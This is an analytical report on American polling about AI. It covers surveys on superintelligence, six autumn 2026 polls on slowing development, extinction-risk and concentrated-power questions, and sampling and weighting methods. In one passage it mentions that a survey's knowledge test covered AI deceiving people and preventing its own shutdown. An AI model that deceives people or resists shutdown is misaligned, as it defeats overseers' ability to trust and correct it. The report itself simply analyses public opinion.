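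Respondents also rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. The published results list these ratings before the main question. If the questionnaire used the same order, respondents had just considered risks such as human extinction and loss of control when they gave their overall view, but they had also just considered the benefits. They found the two about equally persuasive. Solving all major scientific challenges was rated a good reason to develop the technology by 67%, and potential extinction a good reason not to by 66%.

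A sponsor can influence a poll without changing anyone's answers, by choosing which positions to offer and which to add together. Later in October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in. The survey's categories closely match that demand, which is a reason to look at the separate answers before the total. Readers can do this because the pollster published the description and much of the breakdown.

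The institute also reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This is weaker evidence than the main question provides, because respondents there had to choose one position, while here they rated several approaches separately and could support them all. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about the same share supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. "Regulation like software" was more popular than the pause, so at least 64% must have supported that too.

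At least 37% of respondents wanted AI regulated both like medicines and like software, since the shares supporting each approach, 73% and 64%, add up to 137%. An American company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine but not to release most software. Some respondents may have reconciled the two approaches, but others were probably showing acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Among people who knew least about AI, 39% even supported unrestricted development, though the most popular approaches in that group were heavy regulation and an immediate pause.

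### The case for describing superintelligence first

The main argument for describing superintelligence in a poll question is that respondents then judge the same thing, whereas they may interpret a vague phrase such as "powerful AI" in different ways. People also form opinions from short descriptions outside polls, such as a few sentences on the news from someone with a view on superintelligence.

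The stronger worry is that the description created the caution it was supposed to measure. As a partial check, Bryson Gillette's survey also tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do, and the lowest scorers were the least cautious. Among people who got seven or fewer of the 16 answers right, 49% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 72% of those who got at least 12 right. If the description had mainly frightened people who knew nothing about the subject, the lowest scorers should have been the most cautious.

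The test covered AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown, which people who follow warnings about AI would know about. A high score may therefore partly measure exposure to those warnings. People who said they were experts, unlike those who scored well, tended to support superhuman AI. In the group that supported it, 36% said they had advanced or expert knowledge, and 42% used AI tools every day.

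A later poll by the same firm, Bryson Gillette, defined superintelligence much more briefly. It described AI that outsmarts people in almost every area, and gave strategy, persuasion and research in science as examples. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It found that 58% said companies should not build superintelligence, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A majority against building it therefore doesn't depend on the long description used in 2025, though a year of news about AI separated the two polls.

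The 58% may still include people with different views. In 2025, about as many people would never allow superhuman AI as would wait for proof of safety, and both groups could say they oppose it today. The new question was also about *companies* building superintelligence, so someone who distrusts OpenAI might answer differently about a public laboratory.

### Six polls on slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down, and the question of how fast companies should develop their next models became urgent. Six pollsters asked Americans about the pace of development within about three weeks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of one of these polls, which the research firm Public First carried out for the news outlet Politico. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the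 wording and results of four others, including one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze, 13–15 Sept | 2,064 adults, online | AI is good enough now, so pause; or continue for the benefits | Pause 48%; continue 31%; don't know 22% |
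| CBS News/YouGov, in Hendrix, 16–18 Sept | 2,051 adults, online | US companies should stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up | Stop 12%; slow down 43%; keep pace 37%; speed up 7% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, four days to 20 Sept | 1,277 adults, online | Slowing down AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%; bad 13%; the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac, in Hendrix, 24–27 Sept | 1,202 adults, telephone | US companies should stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%; slow down 47%; keep pace 14%; faster 5% |
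| AP-NORC, in Hendrix, 24–28 Sept | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; not fast enough 8% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, in Hendrix, 2–5 Oct | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly 71%; about right 21%; too slowly 1% |

Two polls in this table ended three days apart. A campaigner could cite one to claim that nearly half of Americans want a pause, and an AI company could cite the other to claim that only one in eight wants to stop.

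### What a middle option does to a pause

Politico's poll had no option for people who want AI development to slow down but not stop. They could choose the pause as the nearer option, choose to continue because they didn't want a complete halt, or say they didn't know. The CBS News poll included "slow down" as an option, and 43% of respondents chose it.

If the two samples held the same views, the 12% who told CBS News they wanted to stop could account for at most a quarter of the 48% who chose Politico's pause. At least 36 points would have to come from people who preferred to slow down, or even to keep the current pace, when offered those options. The middle option in the CBS News poll probably also explains why almost everyone in it picked an answer, while 22% told Politico they didn't know.

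However, a pause is usually temporary and a stop may not be, so some of those 36 points may come from people who wanted a real halt but not a permanent one. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report on the poll, shows that respondents who chose Politico's pause option were also agreeing that AI is good enough now. Someone who wanted development paused but thought chatbots were still useless could not express both views. Someone who was happy with today's chatbots and gave little thought to risk might have liked the pause option for that reason alone.

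Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that Public First offered the same two choices in five other countries, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. Support for a pause varied by only six points, from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. In the United States, the share choosing the most restrictive option varied far more, from 12% to 48%, depending on the question pollsters asked.

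Poll results depend on more than whether a middle option is offered. CBS News and Quinnipiac both offered four choices, ranging from stopping development to speeding it up, but Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping, compared with 12% in the CBS News poll. Only 14% in the Quinnipiac poll would keep the current pace, compared with 37% in the CBS News poll. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 4.3 points, so chance can't explain gaps of this size.

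The most likely explanation is Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for stopping and suggests that the stop would be temporary. It also makes choosing the current pace seem like saying that companies should continue before anyone knows whether their systems are safe. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS News asked about all AI research and development, which includes work on new medicines. Earlier questions may also have contributed. Quinnipiac lists its questions on human survival, guardrails and safety standards before the one on pace, so if interviewers followed that order, respondents had already spent several minutes on the dangers of AI.

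Leaving out the status quo as an option can inflate support for caution even more. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Six weeks later, Fox News asked a similar sample whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. This time, 59% said too quickly and 33% said about right. Many of that 33% would probably have counted as wanting to "go slow" in December, since the only alternative was rapid development.

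Reuters/Ipsos asked about a similar choice in September. In that poll, 73% of respondents said safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping the United States ahead, and 23% disagreed. Only 55% of the same sample called a slowdown good, so at least 18% of respondents put safety first without saying that a slowdown would be good. They may think companies can be careful without slowing down, or they may have no view on speed.

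### Too fast, but carry on

AP-NORC and *The Economist* asked people to describe the pace of AI development, while CBS News and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about it. A person can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting companies to slow down. YouGov ran both the *Economist* poll, in which 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, and the CBS News poll two weeks earlier, in which 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down. Differences between polling firms therefore can't explain the 16-point gap, but the *Economist* sample included only registered voters, which may explain part of it.

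Some people may want American companies to carry on because of competition with China, which President Trump cited when he rejected a slowdown. But the gap between the two polls is only slightly wider among Republicans, and it should be much wider if this were the main reason. Among Republicans, 59% said AI was advancing too quickly and 41% wanted companies to slow or stop, a gap of 18 points. The gap was 16 points among independents (74% and 58%) and 14 points among Democrats (82% and 68%). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China highly important for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

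However, whether Republicans appear to agree with Democrats can depend on the question. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, which suggests bipartisan concern. But when CBS News asked what companies should do, most Republicans did not want them to slow down. In Politico's poll, Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

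### What survives every wording

The six polls differed in wording, date, sample, earlier questions and the way pollsters reached people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. A controlled test would split one sample at random and change only the wording.

Even an identical question can produce different results. In April 2023, YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported the pause. Later that month, YouGov asked the same question of about a third of a new sample of 1,000, and support was 61%. The margin of error on the difference is about 5.4 points before weighting, so chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point fall. By then the leaders' open letter was older news, and YouGov had also changed the questions that came before this one in the survey. Similar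 causes could easily produce an eight-point difference between two of the autumn polls.

Some results are too consistent for such causes to explain. In all six polls, people who wanted AI to slow down, or thought it was moving too fast, outnumbered those who were content with the pace or wanted a faster one. The gap was smallest in the CBS News poll, at 55% to 44%, and largest in Quinnipiac's, at 77% to 19%. The first group was a majority in every poll except Politico's, where it would be 61% if people who didn't know were excluded.

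Few people want faster development. In the four polls that let people ask for more speed or call the pace too slow, 1% to 8% did. The 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who thought a slowdown would be bad may include people who like the current pace.

However, none of the six polls found a majority for stopping, even temporarily. The closest was Politico's 48%, in a poll without a middle option. According to TIME, Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, concluded from its 2024 polling that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but don't want to give the industry free rein either. His organization might have gained more from a public demand for a halt, which makes his observation more convincing. Some earlier polls did find majorities for a pause, but YouGov's 2023 question limited it to six months and some kinds of AI, and respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey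 could support a pause along with other, milder approaches.

All six polls followed weeks of alarming news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, so some respondents may have been agreeing with the companies' own leaders. But the preference for a slower pace is older than this news. Fox News found in January 2026 that 59% thought AI was developing "too quickly", and the AI Policy Institute found in 2023 that 72% wanted to slow its development. The recent news may have strengthened these views or made them easier to express.

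### Extinction

Questions about human extinction allow an even wider choice of headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico as reporting that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 63% figure understates how many people think AI *could* destroy humanity, because anyone who sees even a very small risk thinks it could. It also overstates how many are "terrified", as Landymore's title puts it, since the largest group within the 63% saw only a moderate risk.

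The pollsters did not tell respondents how large a "moderate" risk is, so one person may mean a 5% chance and another 50%. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. A respondent who shared his estimate could have chosen either "moderate" or "significant".

Quinnipiac asked about concern instead of probability, and 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Concern is likely to be more common than a belief that the risk is high, because people can reasonably worry about an unlikely disaster if it is bad enough.

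The results come closer together if only the stronger answers count:

| Poll, 2026 | Broad count | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, September | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 37% see a significant risk or near-certainty |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% at least somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, October | | 33% see a "high risk" |

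The last row comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The three questions measure different things, so their agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, about a third of Americans chose a strong answer whichever pollster asked, and most of the variation comes from people with milder views.

Older data suggest that it takes little for people to say they are "somewhat concerned". In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). For an asteroid the figure was 37%, and for an alien invasion 25%. Fewer of the same people were concerned about extinction from any cause (43%) than about extinction by nuclear weapons alone. The answers make no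 sense as probabilities, because extinction from any cause includes extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov explains that naming a cause makes people more likely to say it worries them, and Quinnipiac's question also named a cause.

People who fear for human survival may be worried about humans misusing AI rather than a superintelligence escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Some of the 73% may have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind. A slowdown might help with those dangers, but so might tighter control over who can use existing systems.

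Voters who fear that AI will end humanity rarely make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI would probably end humanity and still put two other issues ahead of it. "Don't care" is too harsh, since someone who can't pay the rent may rank prices first and still be afraid of AI. But most people who believed that a technology would probably kill everyone would presumably rank it near the top, so many of the 27% may have held that belief only loosely. The poll also took place before the September warnings, and some of these voters may have changed their priorities since.

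## Polls on monopoly and concentrated power

Many Americans are also uneasy about who owns the most powerful AI systems, a concern that slowing AI development would not address. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, 71% thought technology companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies and would gain from limits on the largest ones, commissioned the poll.

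People who worry about an AI monopoly may fear different things. Some fear that a company without rivals could charge more and neglect its product. Others fear political influence, which doesn't require a monopoly, since five rival companies can lobby for the same law. Some fear private control of AI so powerful that nobody could resist its owner. Low prices would not reassure them, because a company could give its chatbot away and still dominate governments. And some fear that AI systems themselves will gain power, in which case the company that built them would lose control along with everyone else.

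These fears have different remedies. Breaking up a dominant AI company might bring prices down, but it would leave several companies building the same technology. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control might prefer one cautious developer to five in a race. If a pollster asks only whether companies have "too much power", the answers can't show which remedy people want.

### Which fears pollsters have asked about

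The most detailed questions on competition come from Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), for which the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 adults that September. After reading that four companies dominate AI, 75% of those asked said big technology companies "should not have so much power" over it. The question closest to the subject of prices was about a proposal to regulate these companies as public utilities, which would have to charge "transparent, uniform prices". About 76% agreed with the proposal, but that doesn't show whether they expected chatbots to become more expensive. In an older poll, YouGov's *Antitrust Policy*, only 22% saw little or no competition in technology, compared with 38% in pharmaceuticals.

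Campaigners have commissioned polls on political influence. The Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) presents a Morning Consult survey of 1,800 voters from December 2025. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports that 61% of them thought Big Tech had too much influence over policy in Washington. Voters may say the same of other industries. *Who Americans Think is Influencing Politics* (Alderman Boudreau, 2026) reports that Americans saw oil and gas as the most influential industry. A poll by the communications firm Burson found that 66% were concerned about the influence of large corporations. That could mean influence over lawmakers, markets or culture, so it is unclear which of these worried respondents.

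YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about political, economic and cultural power separately. In May 2026, YouGov asked 2,170 US citizens about 40 groups, with each person judging a random 20. Tech executives and bankers tied on economic power, with 51% saying each group had a lot of it. But 44% thought tech executives had a lot of political power, compared with 35% for bankers, and the gap in cultural power was wider, at 31% to 17%. Americans who think tech executives are powerful therefore seem to mean more than that they are wealthy.

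Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents wanted the US government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15% wanted AI companies to have it. But people can also see company control of AI as a protection against the government. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) covers a poll of 1,976 adults taken in February, during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over military use of Anthropic's AI. In that poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies must give the military full access. Some of these respondents may fear unchecked power whoever holds it.

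A 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll more clearly separates fear of AI companies from fear of AI itself. About four in ten respondents expected large technology companies to gain the most power, while nearly one in five expected AI systems to. That fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. However, the Johns Hopkins figures measure expectations, and someone could expect companies to gain the most power without being worried about it.

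| Fear | Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices and lost competition | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sept 2023 | "Would you support or oppose a proposal to break up the big AI companies?" | 68% support |
| Political influence | Morning Consult, in Axios, Dec 2025 | Big Tech's influence over policy in Washington | 61% too much |
| Private control of a decisive technology | Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | "Concentration of power in whoever creates technology", as a reason not to develop superhuman AI | 65% good reason |
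| AI systems gaining power | Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | "AI systems becoming impossible to control", as a reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% good reason |
| Private control or AI systems | Johns Hopkins, 2026 | Who will gain the most power | About 40% large technology companies; nearly 20% AI systems |
| Unclear | Burson | Influence of large corporations | 66% concerned |

### Six risks with nearly the same score

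The 65% in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which Bryson Gillette asked Americans about six risks. The other five scored almost the same, so the 65% may not reflect a specific fear of what the makers of superhuman AI would do with their power. The last two columns show the results for people who scored high and low on the survey's test of knowledge about what AI can already do.

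| Possible reason not to develop superhuman AI | Good reason, all | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
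| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The top five scores are too close to rank. Extinction and concentrated power, for example, are one point apart. If one respondent in five called only one of the two a good reason, the margin of error on that difference would be about two points before weighting (1.96 × √(0.2/2,000)).

The results for expert-level AI vary just as little between risks. Between 59% and 64% of respondents considered each of the six risks a good reason not to develop it, including 63% for "massive concentration of wealth and power." That item also combines two worries, so a person who fears inequality but has never thought about corporate power could agree with it.

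People who were already alarmed about AI may have accepted every reason for caution they were offered, or they may have considered each risk and found them all serious. The answer scale could pick up differences, because when respondents rated the benefits of expert-level AI in a similar format, the results ranged from 57% to 83%.

The last two columns support the first explanation. High scorers were 27 points more likely than low scorers to call concentrated power a good reason, and 31 points more likely to say so of extinction. Answers therefore differed far more between high and low scorers than between these risks. High scorers set only the transformation of society apart, rating it at least nine points below everything else. They rated concentrated power level with two risks that come from the AI itself, so even their answers do not show a separate fear of monopoly.

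### Making people choose

To find out whether concentrated power worries people more than other risks, a pollster has to stop them from giving every risk the same rating. The simplest method is a forced choice, where each person names the most worrying risk, but this discards everything below first place. If half the public feared extinction most, half feared job losses most, and everyone put concentrated power second, concentrated power would score zero. A full ranking would keep that information, but few people can put a dozen risks in a meaningful order.

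Best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, is a compromise in which the pollster shows each person a few items at a time, asks which is the most worrying and which the least, and repeats this with other combinations. Suppose the items are extinction, loss of control, job losses and concentrated power, and a woman picks extinction as the most worrying and job losses as the least. Her two answers settle five of the six comparisons between pairs, leaving open only whether loss of control worries her more than concentrated power.

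A simple score for each item is

(times chosen as most worrying − times chosen as least worrying) / times shown

If concentrated power appeared 2,000 times and people chose it 700 times as the most worrying item and 300 times as the least, its score would be (700 − 300) / 2,000 = +0.2. Researchers often fit a statistical model instead. In this model, the chance of choosing item *i* as the most worrying of a set is e^uᵢ / Σe^uⱼ, where *u* is the strength of worry about an item and the sum covers every item in the set. An item whose *u* is 0.7 higher than another's is about twice as likely to be chosen.

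A respondent can't agree with everything in such a survey, so acquiescence distorts the results much less. But the scores are only relative. Someone who isn't troubled by any of the risks must still call one of them the most worrying, so a calm public could produce the same scores as a terrified one. A pollster would also need ordinary ratings to tell the two apart.

Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports a best-worst study of AI priorities among 2,012 adults in March 2026. The three highest priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Using AI to solve complex problems in fields such as health also ranked above concerns about jobs and the environment. The desire to keep humans in charge is close to the fear that AI systems will gain power. Concentrated corporate power was not in the top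 three, either because people ranked it lower or because it was not among the options.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used the same method to compare the importance of 40 national issues. AI came 30th, though it was rising faster than any other issue. So most Americans who fear AI companies' power probably want politicians to deal with other issues first.

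Open questions test whether people raise concentrated power unprompted. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) analyses spoken answers from 1,087 adults, whose most common worries were a lack of regulation, jobs and misinformation. Concentrated power was not among them, though some people who complained about weak regulation may have had powerful companies in mind.

### Breaking up AI companies or owning them

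Vanderbilt's 68% in favour of breaking up the big AI companies is high partly because of how the poll asked the question. The introduction gave safety, competition and opportunities for small businesses as reasons for a breakup and attributed the only argument against it to the companies. Respondents could choose only "support" or "oppose". When YouGov asked whether the government should break up big tech, 46% agreed, 28% disagreed and 26% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 62% agreed, so the "not sure" option alone could explain most of the gap between the two polls.

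In the Vanderbilt survey, support for government AI experts fell after respondents read a counterargument. At first, 77% supported a proposal for a team of AI experts within the federal government. Respondents then read that some people think government is already too big, and chose between government experts and private contractors. The government experts were preferred by 62%, and among Republicans the share fell from 65% to 44%.

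Support for a break-up is also weak evidence that people consider it a priority. In NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026), 13% thought "breaking up large American companies" should be a top priority for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. That was the lowest share for any option listed. NetChoice is a trade association for internet companies and had an interest in that result. But its 13% is compatible with Vanderbilt's 68%, since people can support a break-up and still want regulators to work on prices first.

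*Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2026) reports an experiment on which concerns about large companies increase support for antitrust action. The researchers randomly assigned 4,016 Americans to one of five real antitrust cases, such as the US government's case against Google. Participants then read about the company's market share, its harm to consumers, its unfair practices or an unrelated scandal, while a control group read nothing more. Information about consumer harm raised support for the side suing the company by 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), and an effect was still detectable a month later. Information about market share had little or no effect, although participants believed it. None of the cases was about AI, but the result suggests that telling people a few companies dominate AI would not be enough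 to make them want a break-up.

Another remedy, public ownership, would leave a dominant company intact but change who profits from it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund, and Gizmodo quotes him calling this a tax "not on profits, but on stock". Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the plan in June 2026, naming Sanders to a random half of them. Support was 64% in that half and 69% in the other. With about 845 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points before weighting and more than five after, so the difference could be due to chance.

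Other questions about public ownership have produced much lower figures. In February 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters about a federal sovereign wealth fund, which it defined as an investment fund owned by a government. Support was 36%, with 37% against. Only 10% had been able to say correctly what such a fund was. In August 2025, it found that just 23% thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company. But in a poll reported by The Washington Times (2025) that month, 62% said the government should have a stake in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayers' money.

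Much of the difference between 23% and 69% probably comes from the reasons included in the questions. The Washington Times poll mentioned what taxpayers had paid, and Verasight described a fund "owned by the American public", which may sound more attractive than one owned by the government. Dislike of AI companies could also have raised support in Verasight's poll, but measuring that effect would require asking the same question about another industry, such as oil companies.

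### Old distrust or new fear

Americans were growing less satisfied with the power of big companies well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Gallup found that 48% were satisfied with the size and influence of major corporations in 2001 and 35% in 2016. By January 2026 the share was 22%, according to a Gallup newsletter reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse. Half of the 26-point fall had happened by 2016.

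Many Americans want tech executives to have less power, but at least as many want the same for some other powerful business people. In May 2026, YouGov asked whether it would be better if each of 40 groups had more or less power, and 49% wanted less for tech executives. The share was the same for bankers and higher for chief executives (55%), Hollywood executives (56%) and billionaires (62%). These were the five highest shares. The results suggest a general dislike of powerful business people more than a particular fear of those who build AI.

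Large majorities in a CBS News poll thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. This suspicion does not seem specific to AI companies, because people are also cynical about companies' motives in general. Cygnal's *79% of Voters Distrust Corporate America, Even Republicans* (2026) takes its title from a poll of 1,500 likely voters.

Opinion of technology companies has changed quickly, which can be cited as evidence that the fear is new. In June 2026, 52% of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of president can't explain the shift. Confidence in large technology companies has also fallen, from 32% when Gallup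 first asked about them in 2020 to a record low of 20% in June 2026.

But this decline began before ChatGPT, and "Big Tech" includes social media companies and online shops. Confidence in big business as a whole was 17% in the same poll, only three points from the figure for Big Tech (Gallup, 2026). Americans may have come to distrust technology companies about as much as they distrust other large firms.

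A third possible cause is the president's dealings with business, such as taking government stakes in companies. In December 2025, Gallup asked whether big business, big labor or big government was the greatest threat to the country, and 40% of independents chose business, up from 26% in 2016. Jeffrey Jones, an editor at Gallup, told Axios (2026) that the increase might be a reaction to these unusual dealings.

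The long-running series can't settle the argument because their questions are about size, influence and confidence, which mainly concern competition and politics. Nearly one in five respondents in the Johns Hopkins poll expected AI systems to gain power, and distrust of big business can't by itself explain a fear of that. Fear of private control of superhuman AI is harder to classify, since a person might fear it because the technology is new or because a corporation would own it. A pollster could separate the two reasons by asking a random half of a sample about the technology if a company controlled it, and the other half about the same technology if a public laboratory did.

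Most of the polling on AI and concentrated power is American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, but it mainly compares views on AI's benefits, nervousness about AI and trust in institutions to manage it. Trust in government to regulate AI was highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. People who expect their government to restrain AI companies have less reason to fear the companies' power, so the American results may not hold in Southeast Asia.

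## Who answers: samples, careless respondents and machine-written answers

Polls can also differ because different people answer them. American pollsters find respondents in three main ways, and each way misses some people.

| Type of poll | How people enter | Who is likely to be missing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | The pollster picks home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invites people to join | People who ignore the invitation or drop out later | Pew; AP-NORC, which uses the AmeriSpeak panel; the Gallup Panel |
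| Telephone poll | Interviewers call numbers picked at random | People who don't take calls from strangers | Quinnipiac |
| Opt-in panel | People sign up, often through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards | People who are rarely online or have no interest in surveys | YouGov, including its polls for Anthropic and CBS News |

Random sampling still depends on people agreeing to take part, and fewer now do. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, report that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. Response rates for telephone polls average under 10%.

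A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who refuse think differently from those who answer, which can happen when the reason for refusing is connected with the question. Druckman and colleagues suggest that people who refuse may have less trust in institutions. Someone who distrusts institutions in general may throw away a letter from a research centre or hang up on a university's interviewer. If so, polls overstate trust in AI companies, and the answers pollsters collect can't show by how much.

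Weighting can correct some of the bias in a sample, but only if the people who answer resemble those with the same traits who don't answer. Sometimes the two groups differ. Trump supporters, for example, have been less willing than other Americans to answer probability surveys, and weighting by traits such as education and race hasn't fully corrected for that. Opt-in panels are harder to weight because nobody knows how their members came to differ from everyone else, so pollsters have to guess which traits matter.

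### How accurate the samples are

The best way to test a sample is to ask questions whose answers are already known. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared the answers of 29,937 Americans surveyed in 2021 with 28 figures from government surveys and records, on subjects such as health, work and voting. About 5,000 people from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources answered the same questionnaire. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the probability panels by 2.6.

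The gap was wider for adults under 30, at 11.2 points to 3.6. Because Gallup's polls use a probability panel, this is a reason to take the fall they found in young adults' trust more seriously than a similar result from an opt-in sample.

Pew runs one of the three probability panels, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Druckman and colleagues describe a large body of research with similar findings. All three probability panels also overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though Pew's weighting included volunteering and voter registration. People who vote and volunteer seem more willing to join panels.

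The advantage of probability samples may be smaller for opinions than for facts. No government record shows how many people trust OpenAI, so nobody can check polls on that question against one. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, accepted that the two kinds of poll can give similar results when they measure what adults as a whole think about a subject. Opt-in polls have also forecast recent presidential votes at least as well as probability polls. The American National Election Studies, a respected academic survey, missed the 2024 result by about 5.7 points. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, conclude that random sampling no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey.

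The type of sample matters less in an experiment, where researchers compare groups within the same sample. Opt-in samples often reproduce the direction of an effect even when their estimates of the overall level of opinion are wrong.

### Whether people interested in AI are likelier to answer

Anthropic's survey covered only people who use the internet, but YouGov weighted the results by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity to match all US residents aged 16 and over. Retired women who are online therefore also represent retired women who aren't, even though those offline have presumably never used a chatbot. Weighting by these traits would not remove that difference. Pew avoids some of the problem by letting people answer by telephone.

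The resulting error depends on how many people in the sample are the wrong kind and how much their opinions differ from those of the people they replace. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. If daily users replaced non-users in 10% of the sample, the overall share who were worried would be wrong by 10% of the 16-point gap, or 1.6 points. The error would be larger for opinions of the companies. Among Britons, the unfavourable share was 42 points higher for people who had never used AI than for daily users, so the same mistake would shift the overall share by 4.2 points.

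Weighting gave no sign that Anthropic's sample had too many heavy AI users. People who used AI daily both at work and at home made up 2,717 of the 51,993 respondents (5.2%), and weighting raised their share to about 6%. Panel members might still use AI more than other people of the same age and education, which weighting would not detect.

Once people have joined a probability panel, their interest in AI probably has little influence on whether they answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of those who started a February 2026 survey quit partway. Pew loses most people during recruitment, before asking them about AI.

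### The design effect

The design effect measures how much precision a poll loses, mainly through weighting. It is the variance of a result (the square of its standard error) divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. When unequal weights are the only cause, a common approximation is

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

where n is the number of respondents and w is each one's weight. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

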